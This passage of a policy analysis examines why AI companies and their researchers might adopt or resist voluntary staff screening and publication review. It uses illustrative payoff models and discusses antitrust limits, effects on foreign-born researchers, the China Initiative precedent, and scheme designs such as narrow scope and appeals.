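OpenAI was unusually frank about this incentive. Lehane described a bargain in which companies would give the government access to their knowledge in exchange for relief from the 781 AI bills that American states had introduced that year. Participating companies would receive protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He acknowledged that only Congress could override state laws.

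Anthropic was less opposed to compulsion. It wrote that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national-security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. Both submissions were mainly about models, so they are indirect evidence of how either company would respond if threatened with compulsory staff screening.

Events in June 2026 made the bargain look less reliable. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic before putting its own voluntary model reviews into effect. This shows that a voluntary scheme doesn't guarantee companies protection from sudden orders, although the dispute was not about staff screening.

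Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that represents some leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process". Some people in the industry wished for a return to regulation like President Biden's. A company that fears an unpredictable order may prefer a clear compulsory rule, especially one that binds its competitors.

### Why each company may leave screening to the others

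A company can gain less from its own screening than everyone gains in total. Suppose there are *N* companies, and screening costs each company *c* and protects secrets worth *a* to it. Each company that screens also gives every company, including itself, shared security worth *b*. For example, a spy who learns less from one lab also learns less about methods that other labs use.

If *m* other companies screen, a company gets *mb* if it doesn't screen and *a* + (*m* + 1)*b* − *c* if it does. The difference is *a* + *b* − *c*, however many others take part, so a company will prefer not to screen if *c* is greater than *a* + *b*.

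If all of them screen, each gets *a* + *Nb* − *c*, which is more than zero if *c* is less than *a* + *Nb*. So when *c* is between *a* + *b* and *a* + *Nb*, every company would gain if all of them screened, but each does better by leaving it to the others, which economists call free-riding.

With two companies, let *a* = 2, *b* = 2 and *c* = 5. If both screen, each gets 2 + 4 − 5 = 1. If only one does, it gets 2 + 2 − 5 = −1 and the other gets 2. If neither does, both get 0.

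| | Both screen | Only one screens | Neither screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 1 each | −1 for the screener, 2 for the other | 0 each |
| Help worth 1.5 to each screener | 2.5 each | 0.5 for the screener, 2 for the other | 0 each |
| No help, and staff worth 1 move to the laxer company | 1 each | −2 for the screener, 3 for the other | 0 each |
| Help worth 1.5, and the same staff move | 2.5 each | −0.5 for the screener, 3 for the other | 0 each |

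Without help, a company is better off by 1 if it does not screen, whatever its rival does. Help worth more than 1 to each company that screens reverses this. For example, with help worth 1.5, a company whose rival screens gets 2.5 if it screens too and 2 if it does not. If its rival does not screen, it gets 0.5 if it screens and 0 if it does not. The help could be money, intelligence or a contract, but it must go only to companies that screen.

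Losing staff makes the problem worse. If researchers who dislike the checks leave a company that screens for a rival that doesn't, the company loses their work and the rival gains it. When that loss is worth 1, government help worth 1.5 is no longer enough and would have to be worth more than 2.

A larger industry has more to gain from cooperation, but each company has no less incentive to drop out. With six companies and the same values, each gets 9 if they all screen, but a company that drops out while the other five screen gets 10. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *c* for a real lab.

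Screening also benefits the public, which none of the companies takes into account. If each company's screening spares people outside the industry harm worth *g*, screening by everyone is worthwhile for society as long as *c* is less than *a* + *Nb* + *g*. If *c* is between *a* + *Nb* and that total, even an industry acting together would refuse to pay, and the government would have to cover some of the cost.

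For publication review, the companies' interests may instead lead to too much secrecy. A lab that withholds a harmless paper on cheaper training might gain 5 from its lead while other companies and universities lose 10. It will withhold the paper anyway. A government that rewarded every delayed paper would be paying companies to do what they already wanted, while everyone who could have used the research lost out.

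The model also assumes that each company's screening helps the others by the same amount. But if several labs know the same method, a spy needs only one careless lab, and screening at the rest achieves little. Suppose the two companies get the shared benefit of 4 only when both screen. They still get 1 each if both screen, but a company that screens alone gets 2 − 5 = −3 and its rival gets 0. Each company now wants to screen if it is confident that the other will, so companies may need credible proof of each other's checks more than they need a subsidy. In 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team similarly doubted that every laboratory would keep a promise of silence.

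### Acting together

AI companies already have an organisation through which they could cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta had joined by March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Response* (2025). The forum develops shared practices for managing serious risks, and some of its work is on securing advanced models.

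The Forum's members have cooperated against outsiders who copy their models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies share information through the Forum about distillation that breaks their terms of service. An unnamed person familiar with the findings said US officials have estimated that such copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. A company that warns its rivals about an attacker loses little and can expect warnings in return. Joint screening would be harder to sustain, because each member would have to keep paying for its own checks and trust the others to do the same.

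A common standard could set the same checks for the same kinds of job and have an outside auditor confirm that members carry them out. Members would lose fewer staff, because a researcher who left one to escape the checks would face them at the next. She could still join a company outside the group, such as xAI, which was not a member of the Forum in March 2025, or a lab in China, which no American standard would bind.

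The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan by early 2027 to create a standards body without government oversight. The body would focus on AI safety, but it could also write a standard for personnel screening.

American competition law forbids companies from agreeing to suppress competition for workers as well as customers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued six technology companies, including Google and Apple, over promises not to approach each other's employees. All six settled, and four later paid $415 million to settle claims by the employees. A similar pact between AI labs might prevent some leaks, but calling it a security measure would not make it legal.

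A standard under which each company checks its own staff and makes its own hiring decisions would be much safer. A shared list of rejected applicants would be riskier, because one company's false alarm could keep an innocent researcher out of the whole industry. A joint embargo on papers could also cause trouble, because it would keep ideas from smaller competitors and stop labs from competing for researchers by offering more freedom to publish. Companies could reduce the risk by agreeing on how to review papers and letting each lab decide which ones to release.

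Even a public statement can lead to a lawsuit. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they claim that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow AI development. The suit alone does not show that the companies broke the law.

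Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. For instance, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would challenge the plan. A favourable answer would reassure labs that wanted a common screening standard, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

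### Who has little reason to screen

Developers of open models gain the least from secrecy. The AI Alliance (2025), a group of companies, universities and non-profits, describes its purpose as accelerating and spreading open innovation in AI. If a developer intends to publish its methods anyway, *a* is close to zero in the model, and publication review would delay their release. Some developers release a model's weights but keep the training recipe secret, which gives them more reason to screen the people who know it.

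Universities have a legal reason to publish their results. A university that agreed to withhold them could lose the exemption for fundamental research under US export rules, and might then need licences before some of its foreign students could work on the project. Its academics also need publications to win jobs and grants. A university would therefore give up more than a company by joining a voluntary scheme, even though it had no plan to sell the results it kept secret.

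Small firms often publish to show recruits and investors what they can do. A security team costs them more per employee, and losing a single recruit matters more to them. A firm that skips the checks can spend less and move faster than one that does them, as is also true of companies that make DNA to order. Yet a small firm may discover a method that both larger labs and foreign states would want. Government help could make the most difference at small firms, but NSPM-11 directs its partnerships at securing the most advanced American AI, which few small firms build.

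## Why do AI companies and their researchers object?

A company may resist screening even if it would gain from it, and its researchers may object for different reasons than its managers. Managers worry about recruitment, speed and government control, while researchers worry about their careers and coming under suspicion. Some OpenAI employees, however, have asked for more security than the company's leaders wanted.

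### Losing researchers from abroad

American labs recruit worldwide, and checks that mainly burden foreigners could persuade some of them to work elsewhere. OpenAI has made this argument publicly. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" in April and asked for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. Researchers who leave the United States take their knowledge with them, so a harsh screening scheme could spread more know-how than it protected.

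Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, support the argument with a finding from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. CSET chose the researchers by how much they published and how often others cited them. The largest groups came from China (50 researchers) and India (14).

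The CSET figure is sound, but it doesn't measure the workforce of AI companies, because many of the researchers it counts worked at universities. "Foreign-born or foreign-educated" also includes naturalised Americans and permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign persons. Far fewer than 70% might therefore need a licence.

The other figure is that 38% of authors at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China. Khawam and Schnabel attribute it to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, and it appears on a web page labelled Version 3.0. MacroPolo, a research group at an American think tank called the Paulson Institute, has closed. Its farewell notice says that no new work will appear on its site, so it is unclear who produced Version 3.0. The compilers say they identified every author of 9,087 papers, but they count only 4,622 people, which seems low because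 most machine-learning papers have several authors. They also say they left out authors from industry where possible, so even an accurate count would reveal little about companies.

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which MacroPolo published before it closed, puts the share of top AI researchers who took their first degree in China higher, at 47% in 2022, up from 29% in 2019. The 38% may be a different statistic, because Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* gives it as the share of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 who had Chinese degrees.

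The dubious page also puts 72% of China-educated researchers in the United States and only 11% in China. But City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. If that is right, American labs already attract a smaller share of these researchers than they used to, and those who do come have better alternatives at home.

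Researchers who have already settled in America seem harder to drive away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that most had stayed in the country, though America may be becoming less attractive to new researchers. A lab might therefore underestimate how many researchers its checks deter, because it would notice resignations but not the people who never applied.

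Khawam and Schnabel reply that graded checks would barely affect most employees. But a lab that wanted to protect its training recipes would have to run closer checks on the researchers who know them, and those are the researchers whose departure would hurt it most.

### Slowing down the research

Dividing research into compartments limits what a spy can learn, but it also keeps researchers from combining ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to notice the constraints from level 3 onwards.

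The RAND team's experts generally did not dispute that strong security was needed or that it would be expensive, but they disagreed sharply about whether measures like these were worth the cost for a particular organisation. The researchers who would have to work inside the compartments had little say, since only one of the twenty participants was a specialist in AI research.

A rough calculation shows how people can agree on the drawbacks and the need but still reach different conclusions. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a rival and a theft would erase that lead. If compartments slow its research by 5%, the lab loses about 0.6 months of progress a year. The compartments are worthwhile only if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 10 percentage points (0.6 ÷ 6). If they slow research by 20%, the reduction has to be at least 40 points.

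| Slowdown | Progress lost each year | Break-even with a 6-month lead | Break-even with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 10 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 20 points | 10 points |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 40 points | 20 points |

These numbers are invented, and a lab can only guess at its own. The calculation also covers only the lab's lead. A government that feared what a hostile state would do with the method might accept a slowdown that the lab would reject.

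OpenAI's experience gives some idea of how restrictions can hamper research. In 2025 the company allowed only staff formally admitted to a sensitive project to discuss it, an arrangement it called tents. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, this frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. But City AM also lists o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, among the projects developed in isolation, so compartments do not rule out major advances, though nobody outside the company can tell whether o1 would have arrived sooner without them.

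Some OpenAI employees thought the company had too little security. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, citing five people familiar with the matter, reports that staff had complained to leaders and the board since before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some of the staff who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

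OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security. According to one of the newspaper's sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. If that is right, the company gave up a lot of engineering time to protect its systems, rather than to vet its staff. The complaints also show that researchers don't object to all security measures. An engineer may want tighter control of the code and still resent questions about her relatives.

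### Suspicion because of origin

After the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, his lawyer, William Pernik, said his client's birthplace seemed to have attracted the most attention. "Where someone was born is not evidence of anything," he told The National (*OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). Pernik pointed out that prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with spying. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

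A defence lawyer has an obvious reason to make this argument, but City AM reported concerns about xenophobia in high-trust technology jobs in 2025, before the case. Accusations can also spread without evidence. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device* mentions an AI researcher turned whistleblower who suggested, without offering proof, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a claim casts doubt on every Chinese employee at both companies, and none of them can disprove it.

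American universities have already been through something similar. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage, but Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Caught in the Crossfire* that it mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin over matters such as undisclosed links to Chinese institutions. They count about 150 academic scientists under open investigation and two dozen facing criminal charges. Agents arrested one of them, the MIT mechanical engineer Gang Chen, in January 2021. His research group dispersed, and prosecutors dropped every charge a year after the arrest.

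The department retired the initiative's name in early 2022. That February, Holden Thorp, who edits the *Science* family of journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) that there was little evidence that the wrongdoing the initiative had uncovered justified the expense and heartache. He was giving an opinion on behalf of a community that the initiative had hurt.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case.

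| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Finds it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
| Does not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worries about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Has thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wants to avoid applying for federal grants (past recipients only) | 45% |
| Is afraid of conducting research | 42% |
| Feels unwelcome in the United States | 35% |

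These figures probably overstate the fear. The survey did not use a random sample, and frightened or angry researchers may have been more likely to answer it. Xie and colleagues warn that its two main sources of bias would exaggerate the initiative's effect. The survey also took place during a wave of hostility towards Asian Americans, and 83% of respondents said someone had insulted them outside work in the past year. Researchers can also think about leaving without doing so. Xie and colleagues found that more scientists were returning to China, but the rise began before 2018 and far more stayed than returned.

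The survey can't show how many researchers would leave an AI company that introduced screening. Its respondents worked at universities, and many feared federal investigators, who can send people to prison. An employer can only dismiss its researchers. Industry researchers also don't depend on federal grants.

Fear of legal liability may also lead company researchers to object to screening. Of the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% said they feared legal liability if they made mistakes on forms and disclosures. A lab that asks employees to list years of travel and foreign contacts gives them many chances to make such mistakes. Even honest employees may worry about this, especially if the government might see their answers.

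In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, began asking universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output of papers fell by about 2% relative to the second, and citations to its papers fell by about 10%, with larger declines among Asian scientists.

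By July 2021, universities had disclosed investigations of 214 scientists, so most of the 35,140 had never been suspects. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, although COVID-19 makes the later years harder to interpret. In interviews, scientists mentioned lost funding, fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and reluctance to start new projects with China. AI companies rely much less on joint projects with Chinese universities, so the 10% figure may not apply to them. But the study suggests that investigations can change the behaviour of many more people than those investigated.

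A lab can reply that it will check people because of their access and conduct, whatever their origin. American law already forbids most discrimination by nationality. But questions about foreign contacts affect immigrants most, because they have the most to declare. The lab's reply would be stronger if it could show that employees in the same job go through the same checks, and that nobody has lost access just for having a relative abroad.

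### Hiding safety problems

Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from learning that a model is dangerous. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and other organisations in a letter to the Senate. The signatories wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory, independent audits. They were writing about AI models in general, but a company that can withhold any paper as sensitive has another way to control what outsiders learn.

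Researchers inside the labs have more at stake personally. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI alleged a "significant breach of trust", according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that the three published a letter giving their own account of the dismissals. The case shows that safety researchers can lose their jobs over rules about sensitive information, which may make their colleagues more cautious about what they share, but it doesn't show that OpenAI suppressed a safety finding.

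No frontier AI company appears to have published a policy exempting safety research from publication review, though that is the obvious answer. A complete exemption would also be hard to defend. RLHF came partly out of research on making AI safe and became one of the most valuable training methods in the industry. A paper showing that a certain kind of training teaches models to deceive their users may have to describe that training, which could help others reproduce it.

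A faster and narrower review would be more practical. For example, reviewers could have two weeks to remove training settings from a safety paper but no power to remove the finding that the model behaves dangerously. If they thought the finding itself would help an attacker, they could send it to a government testing body or another lab while the company worked on a fix. Whistleblower protection, which the RAND team puts at level 2, helps a researcher report a danger but doesn't give her the right to publish the evidence.

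### Fear of what comes next

Companies may also refuse a small request because they expect a larger one to follow. The cryptographer George Davida made this objection to voluntary review in 1981, and AI companies have had more reason to share it since the dispute of June 2026. Anthropic called the government's order to cut off foreign users "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

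Others in the industry were less willing to complain openly. PYMNTS reported that an unnamed policy adviser who works with the major labs said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the model approval process "opaque" and "almost vibes-based". Both were talking about model releases, but their comments are also relevant to staff screening, because a company that considers the government unpredictable will hesitate to give it a list of its most important researchers.

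In September 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, a bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report on their voluntary vetting of personnel. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that suppliers would have to describe their vetting policies when they bid for a contract and recertify the information at least every 90 days. As described, the bill would not set a standard for the vetting, but the Pentagon would find out if a supplier dropped its checks.

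Broader rules may follow. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Democrats will have a new opportunity to regulate AI when they take control of Congress in 2027, though President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. This somewhat weakens the companies' objection, because refusing a voluntary scheme won't prevent compulsory rules if they are coming anyway, and a company that has tried voluntary screening can show legislators which checks work.

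Employees have a different fear, that somebody will use their answers for another purpose. This has a precedent in the China Initiative, when prosecutors charged scientists over what they had left out of grant applications. A lab's files on debts, relatives and travel could interest immigration officials or prosecutors, or the lab itself during a dispute with an employee. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused an AI company's vetting files this way, but employees can't know who would see their answers if their company accepted the government's help with vetting under NSPM-11. Even a company that promises to keep the answers private may have to give them to a court.

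### Costs that favour large companies

A large lab can afford security specialists more easily than a small one. The Straits Times reports that most counter-intelligence jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. It also quotes a recruiter who says top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million, and a former Secret Service agent who says there are too few experienced people to meet demand.

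Three specialists at $350,000 each would cost a company $1.05 million a year. That is $210 per employee at a company with 5,000 staff and $21,000 per employee at one with 50, or $7,000 if the smaller company hires only one specialist. If screening became a condition of government work, a large company might welcome the rule because its smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

The suspicion that large labs support staff screening to hold back competitors remains unconfirmed. Anthropic's proposed purchasing rules would favour companies with strong security, but no large lab is known to have supported staff screening for that reason. Small AI companies don't appear to have published estimates of what screening would cost them.

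Legislators can also exempt small firms. S. 5601 would apply only to companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. But a company also meets the spending test if it uses a model from a developer that has spent that much, so the bill could still cover a fairly small contractor if its contracts were large enough.

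Publication review can also favour large companies by keeping their methods from everyone else. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard of Iris.ai made this complaint about Google DeepMind's restrictions in 2025, warning that researchers across industries would have less access to its work. But she told The Next Web that smaller research communities could set themselves apart from the American giants by embracing collaboration. A small firm that can't match a large lab's salaries can still offer its researchers the freedom to publish, but it would lose that advantage if every company had to review papers in the same way.

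### Designs that reduce friction

Several changes to the design of a scheme would answer particular objections, though some of them make other objections stronger.

| Design | Objection it mainly answers | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Lost talent, slower research | The most valuable researchers still face the deepest checks |
| Published criteria | Suspicion because of origin | Spies can read them too |
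| Appeal | Suspicion because of origin | Some evidence may have to stay secret |
| Expiry dates | Fear of what comes next | A later government can extend the scheme |
| Government-paid checks | Costs that favour large companies | The government may want to see the answers |
| Fast review of safety papers | Hidden safety problems | Reviewers can still overstate the danger |

To keep the scope narrow, a lab could list the projects it wants to protect and give a reason for each. It would screen only the people who know the methods used in those projects, and remove a project from the list once someone else published the same idea. The rest of the staff could share their work as before. Managers would have to avoid listing a project just because secrecy makes it look important.

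The NIH's experience supports publishing the criteria. Its director, Monica Bertagnolli, eventually acknowledged that Asian researchers may feel "targeted and alienated" by the government's actions. *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on politics in health research, reports that she promised new guidelines and that the Asian American Scholar Forum's executive director said written policies help reduce racial bias. A lab could publish which jobs require which checks, and which foreign ties matter, without revealing how its investigators verify the answers. It could also tell staff they may correct an honest mistake on a form without punishment, which would address the fear that Xie and colleagues found.

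An appeal matters most to someone who has already lost access. It should have a deadline, because an employee who waits a year for a decision may win after the project has ended. In the meantime, the lab could pay her normally and give her other research. Appeals would also help the lab by showing which questions keep flagging innocent people.

The scheme, each restriction and the files could all have expiry dates. A company might agree to take part for two years, lift a publication embargo after six months unless a reviewer renewed it, and delete an employee's answers soon after she left unless the law required it to keep them. When the agreement expired, the government would have to ask again, and the company could then demand evidence that the checks had caught anyone. Congress could still pass a law making the scheme compulsory.

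Government money would help small companies most, but the way the government pays affects how much staff trust the scheme. Government investigators can search intelligence files, but employees must give personal information to the state. Employees have less to fear if the government instead reimburses a private investigator and never sees their answers, but a private investigator can't search those files. A lab could use private investigators for most sensitive jobs and government investigators only where a foreign intelligence service is the main threat.
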